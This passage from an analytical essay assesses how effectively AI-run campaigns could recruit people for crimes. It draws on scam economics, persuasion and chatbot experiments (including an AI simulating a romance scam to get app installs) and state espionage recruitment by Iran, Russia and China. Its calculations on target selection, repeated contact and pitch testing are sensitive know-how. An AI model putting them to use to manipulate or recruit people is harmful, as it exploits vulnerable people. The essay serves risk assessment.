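A failed conversation costs more than the computing it uses, though. Herley assumes that the risk of getting caught is negligible, which is questionable for a campaign that asks people to commit crimes. Suppose each wasted conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a campaign worth $200,000. That risk adds $20 to the expected cost of each wasted conversation, which puts the campaign back in the first row of the table. Getting people to talk also costs money, as Chen and colleagues found with their advertisements.

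### Why an implausible opening can pay

The title of Herley's paper refers to emails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it out of a country. Of the emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Naming Nigeria seems like a mistake, because the country was notorious for this fraud.

Herley argues that telling an absurd story may be profitable for an email fraudster. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but everyone who replies needs a long correspondence, and the fraudster loses the most on people who reply but back out before paying. An absurd story puts off most of these people at the start and leaves the most gullible. A more believable email would probably attract more eventual victims, but the fraudster would earn less because so many people who would never pay would also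 reply.

An invented example shows how this depends on the cost of correspondence. A plausible email gets 10,000 replies, 50 of them from people who would eventually pay $1,000. An absurd one gets 200 replies, 20 of them from people who would pay. If each fruitless correspondence costs $20, the plausible email loses $149,000 and the absurd one earns $16,400. If each costs five cents, the plausible email earns about $49,500 and the absurd one about $20,000. The plausible email earns more when a fruitless correspondence costs less than about $3.

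If an AI handles the correspondence, fraudsters have much less reason to put people off, so AI recruitment campaigns may not look as crude as old email scams.

Herley's account of the emails is a theory, and Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that it has no data on success rates. The familiar story may be the best that inexperienced scammers can manage, and a small number of more believable emails may earn more. That would weaken the explanation for the emails, but it wouldn't affect the arithmetic of true and false targets.

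### How well AI models infer traits from text

A campaign could also have a model read what people have written and guess who is willing. Researchers haven't tested that directly, but several recent studies measure how well models infer other things about people.

Zaman and Garimella collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then had the open model Llama 3.3 guess each user's country, gender and age group. They scored the guesses on a scale from 0 to 1, which rises as the model finds more of a group's members and falls as it wrongly includes other people. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group.

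The model did worst on the smallest age group, identifying none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, who made up about one in 18 users. The researchers say it tended to treat an interest in current technology as a sign of youth. A trait found in one person in 10,000 would be far rarer, though a campaign would presumably use a better model. In a group of 212 Indian users, the model scored 0.88 for gender but only 0.52 for voting preference, and voting preference is closer to what a recruiter would need to know.

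Results for inferring personality vary widely. Most researchers compare a model's scores with people's own answers to a questionnaire on five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), small models trained on the ChatGPT histories of 668 people sorted users into three levels of each trait. The models beat guessing in several cases and were right up to 60% of the time, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026).

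*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results. Seven commercial models scored people's personalities from video diaries or recordings of people saying whatever was on their minds. The models' scores agreed with people's own answers about as well as other people's ratings typically do, or better.

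Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found much weaker correlations. Three models read interviews with 555 Americans about recent experiences, and no correlation between the models' personality estimates and people's own answers exceeded 0.27. The difference may come from the material or from the models, which were smaller in this study. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* used Facebook posts, and its best correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.31 depending on the trait.

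When Zhu and colleagues ran a model again on the same interviews, it gave nearly the same scores, so a campaign would gain little by repeating the test. Using different models might help more. Wright and colleagues got the best agreement by averaging the scores of all seven models, which suggests that the models made at least partly different mistakes.

### Inferring a trait and predicting an act

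A personality trait describes how someone tends to behave across many situations. Whether they commit a particular act also depends on who asks, what the asker offers and what else is happening in their life. A model can therefore estimate someone's traits accurately and still be wrong about what they would do.

Traits are linked to behaviour. The scores in Wright and colleagues' study predicted some of people's daily behaviour and mental health. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* found some evidence that chatbot interview scores help predict work outcomes when added to people's own descriptions of their personality. But these outcomes are far more common than serious crimes. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* says researchers don't yet know whether AI could outperform people's own reports even in predicting major life outcomes such as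 health and career success.

A score that correlates only moderately with willingness is not much use for finding the very few people who are most willing. Suppose willingness and a model's scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. In a population of a million, a campaign that approaches the 10,000 people with the highest scores would reach about 12 of the 100 most willing. The test at the start of this section reached 90 by flagging about the same number of people. To match it, the scores would need a correlation of about 0.8 with willingness.

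Even 12 is probably too optimistic, because 0.3 is roughly the correlation between the better Facebook scores and a personality trait, and that trait is only loosely related to willingness. If the correlation between the trait and willingness is also 0.3, and the model uses no other relevant information, its scores would correlate with willingness at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The top 10,000 would then include about two willing people, compared with one in a random 10,000. A model that predicted willingness directly might do better, but the personality studies don't show by how much.

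### The lack of a validated test

None of these studies tested whether a model can identify people who would do something rare and dangerous. Herley explains that a test for this would be hard to build because training an accurate one might take hundreds of examples of people who said yes, and such people are hard to find without an accurate test. Personality research supports the need for training. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, models trained for the task gave the most accurate scores and models without special training gave the least accurate.

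The rarity of willing people is less of a problem when conversations are cheap. If 100 people per million are willing, a campaign would find 300 of them in about three million conversations, which would cost $150,000 in computing at five cents each. But if only 2% of people reply, the campaign would first have to contact 150 million people. It would also have to check who did the task, since some people agree and never follow through.

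Checking the test also requires examples. If a campaign tried it on 10 people known to be willing and it identified nine, the true share of willing people it identifies could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. One test may not be enough, because people can be willing for different reasons. In one of Herley's examples, a fraudster reaches 34% of potential victims, but only 2% if the victims are split into 20 equal groups that each require a separate attack.

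Errors in the assumptions compound quickly. Herley describes a fraudster who overestimates the share of viable victims tenfold and the gain per victim fivefold, and who believes the test ranks people correctly 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%. The fraudster gets about one seven-thousandth of the expected return. A forecaster who made the same mistakes about an AI campaign would be wrong by a similar factor.

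The lack of a validated test for willingness is a strong objection to any forecast in which an AI picks accomplices from their chat histories. It is a weaker objection if the AI makes everyone the same offer and continues only with those who respond, because then it doesn't have to predict who is willing. Some of those who respond will only be curious, and others will intend to report the offer, so the forecaster still needs evidence of how many would go through with the task.

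## What do repeated and adaptive contacts add?

An AI campaign can write to the same person many times at little cost. How much this adds depends on why people refused before. Asking again is nearly as good as asking someone new if they were busy or in a bad mood, but it gains nothing if they were never going to agree.

### Asking the same people again

Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of agreeing at each contact. The chance of refusing 50 times in a row is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so 50 contacts recruit about 39.5% of people. Now suppose 2% of people have a 50% chance of agreeing each time and the rest have none. The first contact again recruits 1% of people, but the second recruits only 0.5% and the third 0.25%, and the total never passes 2%. In a population of one million, the first contact recruits about 10,000 people in both cases, but 50 contacts recruit about 395,000 in the first case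 and at most 20,000 in the second.

In the mixed population, the success rate falls each round even though nobody becomes less willing. People who agree leave the pool, so a growing share of those who remain will never agree.

The beta-geometric model covers the cases between these two extremes. It gives each person a fixed probability of agreeing at each contact and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average probability is α/(α + β). Among people who have already refused s times, the success rate of the next contact is

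α/(α + β + s)

Every refusal adds 1 to the denominator. For a given average, the rate falls fastest when α + β is small, which is also when people differ most. All four populations in this table have an average of 1%.

| Population | 1st contact | 2nd contact | 10th contact | 50th contact | Total won after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 39.5% |
| Beta, α + β = 10 | 1% | 0.91% | 0.53% | 0.17% | 16.8% |
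| Beta, α + β = 1 | 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.02% | 4.4% |
| 2% agree half the time, the rest never | 1% | 0.51% | 0.002% | 0% | 2.0% |

An experiment with one conversation per person gives only the first column, which is the same for all four populations. Even a second round would barely distinguish the last two, although a campaign would eventually recruit more than twice as many people in one as in the other.

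Fertility researchers use the same model. Couples who conceive easily tend to do so in the first few months, so the chance of success per cycle falls among those still trying. *A comparison of the beta-geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction* (van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues, 2019) explains that a prediction made at the start is too high if a doctor reuses it later for couples still trying. It also describes a version of the model in which some couples can't conceive at all. A forecast of recruitment for a serious crime needs something similar, because many people would presumably refuse however often the AI asked.

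The model has also predicted how long customers keep a subscription. In *How to Project Customer Retention*, Fader and Hardie (2007) fitted it to seven years of data on two groups of customers, then predicted how many would be left after twelve years. The predictions were 2% and 4% too high. Those from an exponential curve, which has customers leaving at a constant rate, were 54% and 30% too low.

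The good fit doesn't prove that each person's probability stays fixed. Fader, Hardie and colleagues later examined changing probabilities in *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*. Someone an AI keeps contacting might come to trust it or get tired of it, and the fixed-probability model leaves out both possibilities.

### People who stop replying

A campaign can repeat its request only to people who keep talking to its AI. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 2,644 Italians registered for four weekly AI conversations, and 814 (31%) completed all four. If the dropout rate was the same at each step, about a quarter of the remaining participants dropped out before completing each conversation.

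Losses of this size would remove most of the gain from repetition. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of agreeing at each contact, but a quarter of those who refuse then stop replying for good. However long the campaign continues, it wins at most

1%/(1 − 0.99 × 0.75) = 3.9%

of the people who entered a first conversation, compared with 39.5% after 50 contacts if nobody drops out.

Good pay can keep people coming back for more conversations. In the Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 999 of the 1,107 people who completed the first of five daily sessions finished all five. They earned $20 an hour plus a bonus for finishing, and got reminders.

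People have less reason to keep using a chatbot once a study ends. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a survey taken four weeks after the experiment. Of the 65 chatbot users who answered, 14 had used the chatbot again and only six were still using it. The comparison group had played word games, and 40 of 65 had kept playing after the study. The participants hadn't sought out a companion app themselves, so people who do may be much more likely to keep using one.

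### How quickly the effect fades

Repeated conversations give people more chances to say yes. Each one might also make the next more effective, but only if its effect lasts until then.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to AI or to expert humans. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 participants rated their views again 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Effects can look more durable over shorter periods. For example, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgements that persisted for at least two weeks.

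A rough calculation shows why the timing of conversations could matter. If the effect shrinks by about 17% a month, it falls from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months. If each new conversation added another 12.9 points, repeating it every ten months would bring the effect to a peak of about 15 points, hardly more than after a single conversation. Monthly conversations would eventually bring it to about 74 points.

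That last figure isn't credible, because people would keep hearing similar arguments and have less and less room to move on a 100-point scale. A forecaster needs to know how much a second or a tenth conversation adds, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

The effect on donations also faded. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect, whether the fundraiser had been an AI or a professional canvasser. A modest effect is still possible, since the AI's lead over the canvassers could plausibly have been as large as 5 percentage points.

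The donation result is more useful for estimating recruits because opinion shifts predict actions poorly. It suggests that a person who did a campaign one favour would need persuading again before doing another months later. This result matters less if people act during the conversation, or if the campaign contacts them at least every few months.

### Do conversations build on one another?

Akbulut and colleagues analysed results from 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. With each session, participants felt slightly closer to the chatbot and said they were slightly more likely to follow its advice. Their stated willingness to follow advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, or roughly 0.3 over the four sessions after the first.

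For some participants, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. This did not speed up either increase, but the number of personal details in these participants' messages grew faster. A recruiter could use such details to decide whom to pursue.

The experiment is weak evidence about recruitment because relationship advice is meant to benefit the person who follows it, and the researchers did not compare participants with people who had only one session. The gradual increase could partly reflect the change of topic each day.

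The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues comes closer to a recruitment campaign because it simulated a romance scam and ended with a request. Participants agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on WhatsApp with each of two partners, one human and one AI, for a study of how people form relationships online. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and offered friendship and emotional support. If a conversation went quiet, the AI could restart it with a friendly message. On the last day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

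About ten of the 22 participants (46%) installed the AI's app, and four (18%) installed the human's. With so few participants, the AI's true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere between a quarter and two thirds. Another ten people withdrew before the end, mainly for lack of time or interest. Counting them as refusals lowers the AI's rate to about 31%.

The comparison between AI and humans has other weaknesses. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred the AI's app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of experience. But participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which suggests they found it much more engaging.

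The biggest problem for estimating the value of repeated contact is that we don't know how many participants would have installed the app on the first day. The week of conversation achieved very little if 40% would have, but a great deal if only 5% would have. Real scammers evidently believe that weeks of trust-building are worth paying for. Insiders told the researchers that scam operations already use AI to help write messages, but leave the final request for money to senior staff because a mistake at that point would waste weeks of work.

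### Small requests that lead to larger ones

A campaign could also start with a small request and ask for more each time, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. In *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) found in two experiments that people who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one. In one experiment, different people made the two requests. If that carries over to AI, a campaign could make the small request from one account and the large one from another.

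Later research found that the technique helps only a little. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, which combines the results of many experiments, gives a correlation of 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of people agree to the larger request overall, this correlation means about 58% agree when the technique is used and 42% when it isn't. The delay between the two requests made no difference, which would suit a slow campaign. But the technique worked only for prosocial requests, such as helping a good cause, and its success depended on whether people got an incentive for the first request.

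*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) traces the effect to several psychological processes. People who have helped once may come to see themselves as helpful, or may want to be consistent. But they may also resent the pressure, which makes the technique less effective.

An AI can go through the same steps within one conversation. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that leading people through a series of growing commitments raised signing by 20.6 percentage points. The average for all eight strategies was 19.7, so this strategy did little or no better than the others.

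Records from a real campaign would probably make the technique of making a small request first look far more effective than it is. Suppose 1% of people would do a risky errand, and all of them are among the 20% who would sign a petition. Then 5% of signers will do the errand, five times the rate in the population, even if signing has no effect on anyone. Only an experiment that randomly decides who gets the small request first can separate this selection from a real effect. The mail-fraud records have the same selection problem.

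### The Moonies' workshops

The best-documented human case of intensive, repeated persuasion is in the sociologist Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), a study of the Unification Church. Outsiders called the church's members Moonies and often accused them of brainwashing recruits. According to BRIN, a catalogue of British religious statistics, Barker's surveys from 1978 and 1979 covered 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them.

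Guests at the two-day workshops were never left alone and received constant flattering attention, according to a review of the book in The Spectator (1984). Of those who volunteered for a workshop, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

A 4% success rate means the workshops failed with 24 out of 25 people, which is hard to reconcile with brainwashing. But full-time membership is a much bigger commitment than any act in the AI experiments, and a campaign that got 4% of people to make a comparable commitment would be extremely dangerous.

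However, the workshop guests were not typical of the people the church approached. An account quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* says that fewer than one in 200 people who visited a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later. If every lasting member had attended a workshop and 4% of guests stayed, fewer than one in eight visitors went on to a workshop. The church had also met many people who never visited a centre. Applying the 4% to everyone an AI contacts would again ignore uptake.

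Most of the losses came early. Only one in ten guests joined for more than a week, but about 40% of those were still members two years later. The members who stayed may have become more committed over time, but the same pattern would appear if everyone's commitment stayed the same and the least committed left first, as in the subscription data. Either way, a recruiter who needs people to work for months learns a lot from who is still there after a week.

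The workshops lasted two days, and a whole group gave the guests attention in person. An AI can spend as many hours with someone, but it isn't clear that messages on a phone can replace the company of other people.

### Trying a different pitch

The falling success rates in the earlier table apply when each person's chance of agreeing stays the same from one contact to the next. A campaign could do better by changing its pitch. If ten pitches each appeal to a different 2% of the population, a campaign that tries all of them could eventually win up to 20% of people, but if all ten appeal to the same 2%, it can't win more than 2%.

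The petition experiments don't show which is closer to the truth. The eight strategies had similar average effects, but that would happen whether they moved the same people or different people. To find out, researchers would have to try a second strategy on people who had refused after the first.

Letting the AI choose its approach during the conversation helped a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that signing rose by 23.7 percentage points when the AI could mix all the strategies, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy. The AI adapted to one person within a few minutes, without learning from other conversations.

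### Learning from rare successes

Human recruiters learn mostly from their own conversations, while an AI campaign can compare results across millions of conversations and adjust every later one. But if very few people agree, it takes many conversations to find out which pitch works better.

Suppose one version of a pitch succeeds with 1 person in 10,000 and another with 2 in 10,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. For rare successes, the number of people needed for each version is then approximately

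7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Here it comes to roughly 235,000 people per version. The table shows how the number grows as success becomes rarer.

| Success rates compared | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1 and 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

These comparisons are easy because one version is twice as effective as the other. The campaign would need about 4.3 million people per version to detect a 20% improvement, from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000.

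Testing both versions on 235,000 people each takes 470,000 conversations. At five cents each, the computing costs only $23,500, but if 2% of people reply, the campaign has to approach 23.5 million people. The test would also yield about 70 recruits, so a plan that needs only a handful of people would succeed or be exposed long before the test showed which version was better.

A campaign can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would require, though. If it tried each version on 50,000 people and kept whichever won more recruits, it would pick the better one about 88% of the time. It could also gradually shift conversations towards the version that seemed to be winning, so that fewer used the other.

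### Learning from early signals

The campaign could learn much faster by measuring something more common than the act itself, such as replies. Distinguishing a reply rate of 2% from one of 4% takes only about 1,100 people per version. Romance scammers already use signals like this to decide whom to pursue. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers drop people who reply infrequently, keep expressing doubts or don't form a rapport.

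The pitch that gets the most replies may not get the most recruits. Suppose one opening message gets replies from 2% of people, and 1 in 200 of those who reply does the task. Another gets replies from 4%, but only 1 in 800 of those who reply does the task. After a few thousand contacts, the second message looks twice as good judged by replies, but it produces half as many recruits: 1 in 20,000 people rather than 1 in 10,000. To detect that difference by counting recruits, the campaign would have to send each message to about 470,000 people. Herley's explanation of the Nigerian emails also depends on the difference between people who reply and people who pay.

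In the petition experiments, opinion change was a misleading signal of which strategy would get the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was very effective at changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. A campaign that chose its script by measuring opinions could easily have picked it. Asking people how much they had learned would have been no better. The AI changed opinions more where participants said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but the correlations with its effect on signatures were −0.15 and −0.16, which could be chance.

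Even the worst script worked fairly well in that case, so choosing the wrong one would not have been a serious mistake. It could be a much worse mistake when recruiting for a dangerous act, because a friendly, harmless-sounding script may get many replies from people who leave as soon as they learn what the task is.

A campaign could reduce this risk by using a signal closer to the act, such as whether people complete a small errand. If 1 in 1,000 people did the errand, the campaign could detect a doubling of that rate with about 23,500 people per version. It would need ten times as many to detect a doubling for an act that 1 in 10,000 people would do. It would still have to find out whether the people who do harmless errands are the ones who would do a dangerous one.

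## What have real recruitment campaigns achieved?

Researchers can't ethically ask people to commit serious crimes, but intelligence services routinely do. Iran, Russia and China have recruited strangers online in recent years, and the countries that catch the recruits publish some figures. These figures are the best available evidence on recruitment for repeated and illegal acts. AI systems have also enlisted people outside experiments, though the known cases are fewer and milder.

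### Iran's offers to Israelis

Iran sends similar offers to many Israelis and works with those who reply. On 18 December 2025, thousands of people received a text message in English, apparently from Iran, that invited them to contact an Iranian embassy online and cooperate with Iranian intelligence. Israeli security officials call this "spray and pray" recruitment, according to Israel Hayom's *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Iranian Intelligence*. Many approaches on social media are just as direct, with the sender claiming to be from Iranian intelligence and offering money for help.

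People who answer often start with a trivial task. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *Haaretz*, which found that handlers asked one young man to buy and photograph a packet of cigarettes, and another recruit to send footage of a hotel lobby. Over time, handlers asked for more, such as photographs of the streets near public figures' homes, and some recruits tried to obtain weapons.

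The most serious cases involve plots to kill. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) dates the first widely noticed case to September 2024, when authorities arrested a 72-year-old man and accused him of entering Iran twice to discuss attacks in Israel. He told interrogators he didn't know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him a million dollars.

Giving recruits increasingly serious tasks looks like the foot-in-the-door technique, but it doesn't show that the technique works, because handlers can reserve the serious tasks for people who have already done the trivial ones.

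The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, publishes yearly figures. According to The Jerusalem Post, prosecutors indicted 25 people in 2025 for spying for Iran, and the Shin Bet thwarted 120 Iranian spying incidents. Iranian plots to use Israelis as spies rose by 400% in 2024 and by another 400% in 2025.

Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* (2026) reports that prosecutors had filed indictments in more than 60 cases by July 2026. On 6 December, Israel National News' *Telegram "agents" group exposed* (2026) reported the arrest of six people in their twenties, including a soldier. Investigators say that five of them carried out tasks in return for cryptocurrency in October and November, including photographing places in three cities.

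### Why these figures give no success rate

Dividing the 25 indictments by the 120 thwarted incidents gives 21%, but this isn't the share of approached people who agreed. The Shin Bet can count only the incidents it discovers, and someone who deletes a message from Iran appears in neither figure. One incident can also involve several people.

The growth figures are just as hard to interpret. A 400% rise means five times as many plots, but Israel Hayom reports that arrests and investigations related to Iranian espionage rose by only a little over 30% between 2024 and 2025. If both figures are right, the number of arrests and investigations per plot fell to about a quarter of the previous year's level (1.3/5 = 0.26).

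Perhaps the extra attempts reached less willing people, or recruits became harder to catch. The Shin Bet may also have become better at noticing failed attempts. It increased its preventive work, which included warning calls, by 200%, and a call may stop someone before they do anything they could be arrested for. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who expected arrests to grow as fast as attempts would have predicted nearly four times too many arrests.

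To calculate Iran's success rate, we would need to know how many people it approached and how many did something for it, including those who were never caught. Both numbers are unknown, so any rate depends on guesses. The table starts from *Haaretz*'s count of 70 or more arrests and assumes that all 70 people did at least one task.

| People approached (guess) | If Israel caught every recruit | If it caught half | If it caught one in ten |
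|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007% | 0.014% | 0.07% |

The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest. The top row probably overstates Iran's success, since a single text message reached thousands of people. The bottom row would mean that Iran had approached about a tenth of Israel's population, which is conceivable for a mass-messaging campaign.

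Israel's population sets a lower limit on Iran's success rate there, without any guess at how many people Iran approached. It can't have approached more than the country's whole population of about 10 million, so if 70 people did something for it, the success rate per person approached is at least 1 in 143,000. That minimum is close to the 1 in 100,000 in the earlier invented example of a risky task. But most of these people took photographs for money, and the rate for acts of violence must be lower. If seven of the 70 would have hurt somebody, every percentage in the table would be ten times too high for violent acts.

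### What Iran got for its money

*Haaretz* found that none of the recruits had access to classified information, nearly all came from poor or marginalised backgrounds, and nearly all earned a few hundred dollars at most. Most people have no access to classified information, so a recruiter who contacts people at random will mostly find people without it.

The *Haaretz* finding may not hold for every case. Prosecutors have charged a reserve soldier with giving an Iranian contact the locations of batteries of Iron Dome, Israel's short-range missile defence system, and details of air bases and operating procedures. They also accuse two air force technicians of keeping in touch with an Iranian agent for about a year. If these charges are true, unselective messages sometimes reach an insider.

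The sources disagree about whether recruits knew whom they were working for. Israel Hayom, drawing on investigations and indictments, reports that the overwhelming majority knew it was Iran. According to New Lines Magazine, *Haaretz* called most of the detainees "clueless" and found that they thought they were answering genuine job offers. Prosecutors have a reason to stress what suspects knew, which suspects have a reason to deny. This matters for forecasting because people who knowingly help an enemy state in wartime are much stronger evidence about willingness to commit serious crimes than people who think they have found odd jobs.

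Some recruits cheated their handlers. Prosecutors accuse two brothers of selling false information to an Iranian for about 100,000 shekels, well over $20,000. One of them, a computer science student, allegedly posed as an officer in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and used AI to forge military documents. The brothers' lawyer acknowledges the contact but argues that the information was false and that they did not harm Israel.

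The Jerusalem Post describes a similar case, in which a man received more than 76,000 shekels from an Iranian agent and an acquaintance used AI to forge two documents about supposed Israeli and American plans to attack Iran. The man told investigators that he only wanted to "scam" the agent. That explanation doesn't fit well with prosecutors' allegation that he also tried to hire other people to commit an assault and set fire to a vehicle.

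Both payments were far larger than the usual few hundred dollars, so some of Iran's best-paid recruits may have delivered nothing of value. If so, they passed every stage of the funnel except the last. An AI campaign would also have to check what its recruits had done, often from photographs and documents that the recruits could fake with AI.

### Russia's recruits in Ukraine and beyond

Ukraine has a partial count of the people approached in Russia's recruitment campaign there. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) runs a Telegram chatbot where people can report attempts to recruit them. It had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). By February 2026 it had received more than 18,000, according to an SBU adviser in LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment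 attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026).

The SBU says that Russia drew 365 Ukrainian minors into sabotage and terrorism between 2024 and 2026, and that they made up almost 26.4% of everyone it recruited (*Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців*, from the news site InternetUA, 2026). That implies about 1,380 known recruits in total (365/0.264).

If everyone Russia approached had either reported it or become a known recruit, 7% of them (1,380 of about 19,400) would have agreed. But most people who get a suspicious offer presumably don't report it. If one in ten of those who refused made a report, the rate would be about 0.8%, and if one in a hundred did, it would be about 0.08%. Undiscovered recruits would raise all of these figures. The counts of recruits and reports also cover different periods, and some reports may be duplicates or mistakes.

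Ukraine can estimate how much sabotage goes unsolved because a burnt-out vehicle or substation is hard to overlook. In *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’*, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) reports more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2026 by August. The SBU and police had solved 249 of them, leaving at least about a sixth unsolved. No such estimate exists for recruits who only take photographs or pass on information, because their work leaves little trace.

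Official counts also depend on whether they cover recruits, suspects or convictions. Ukraine's prosecutors told the same reporters that they had formally named only 45 minors as suspected of working for Russia since the full-scale invasion in 2022. Courts had convicted 23 of them, and the other 22 were still on trial. The SBU's 365 is about eight times the number of suspects and sixteen times the number of convictions. Some recruits may have been too young to prosecute, and the two offices may define recruitment differently. Comparisons between countries should use figures from the same stage of the legal process.

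Recruiters usually offer money. The SBU adviser says they look for people with addictions who need cash quickly, and for teenagers, whom they might ask to photograph a building or carry a package. Some of the packages contain bombs. In one case, two boys aged 15 and 17 were carrying a device to a station when their handler set it off remotely. One boy died and the other lost both legs. Recruits don't need to stay loyal for long if a campaign treats them as expendable.

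Other recruits think they are serving their own country. In 2025, Russian recruiters began phoning people, mostly over 70, and claiming to be from the SBU, Ukraine's security service. They might say that a certain soldier was working for the enemy and ask the person to put a package under the soldier's car. Even after his arrest, one retired serviceman couldn't believe he hadn't been working for Ukraine. The lie made people want to help out of conscience, which they would have had to overcome if asked to betray their country. An AI could tell the same lie by phone or text.

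Recruiters also use blackmail, posing as officers and threatening people with prosecution for supposed offences such as buying medicines from Russian websites, according to the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) in *SSU warns of escalating ‘false flag’ recruitment attempts targeting Ukrainians*. However, Perepechko, in *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*, cites an SBU spokesman who said that most of the more than 700 people detained by then had acted knowingly and that some had been deceived.

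Russia has used Telegram to find helpers elsewhere in Europe too. In Britain, Dylan Earl used the app to contact the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and offered his services, so Wagner didn't have to persuade him. He arranged an arson attack in March 2024 on a London warehouse that held aid and communications equipment for Ukraine, and found other young men to start the fire. A court jailed him for 17 years in 2025.

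### China's search for people with access

Chinese intelligence officers mostly want information that few people have, so they choose their targets more carefully. Suspected Chinese operatives have approached more than 20,000 people in the UK, often through the professional network LinkedIn, according to figures from the head of the security service MI5 in City AM's *MI5 warned Whitehall China uses LinkedIn to spy on MPs*. The University of Portsmouth quotes an earlier MI5 figure of 10,000 disguised approaches on such sites. That figure covered all foreign spies, so the two don't show that China's effort doubled.

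MI5 hasn't published how many of the 20,000 went on to supply anything. If 20 did, the success rate would be 0.1%, and if two did, 0.01%. Luke de Pulford, who runs an international alliance of legislators critical of China, suggests in *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’* that even the lower rate would be acceptable. He says that China sends tens of thousands of messages and that it is worth it "if one or two come back". He is describing what would make the effort worthwhile, and has no inside knowledge of the results.

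A recruitment campaign can be valuable even if it succeeds only once. In 2017, a Chinese contact posing as a recruiter reached Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt, through LinkedIn. Mallory sold secrets to Chinese intelligence, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

*MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes another Chinese operation, in which more than 100 academics with links to the UK contributed to research that China's Ministry of State Security had funded through an institute. Some may not have known where the money came from. Nothing suggests that these academics were among the 20,000 people approached on LinkedIn, so it would be a mistake to divide 100 by 20,000 and conclude that 0.5% were recruited.

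China's recruiters have started letting candidates come to them. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes a shift from messaging targets directly to posting thousands of job adverts for analysts. Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin by the security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, sets out what happens next:

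1. The recruiters rank applicants' CVs by their likely access to sensitive information.
2. In a video interview, they may ask about government contacts or military duties.
3. Applicants write a trial report on a subject such as defence in the Indo-Pacific.
4. The recruiters say that the client needs more privileged information, and usually move the conversation to an encrypted app.
5. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, with more for sensitive material.

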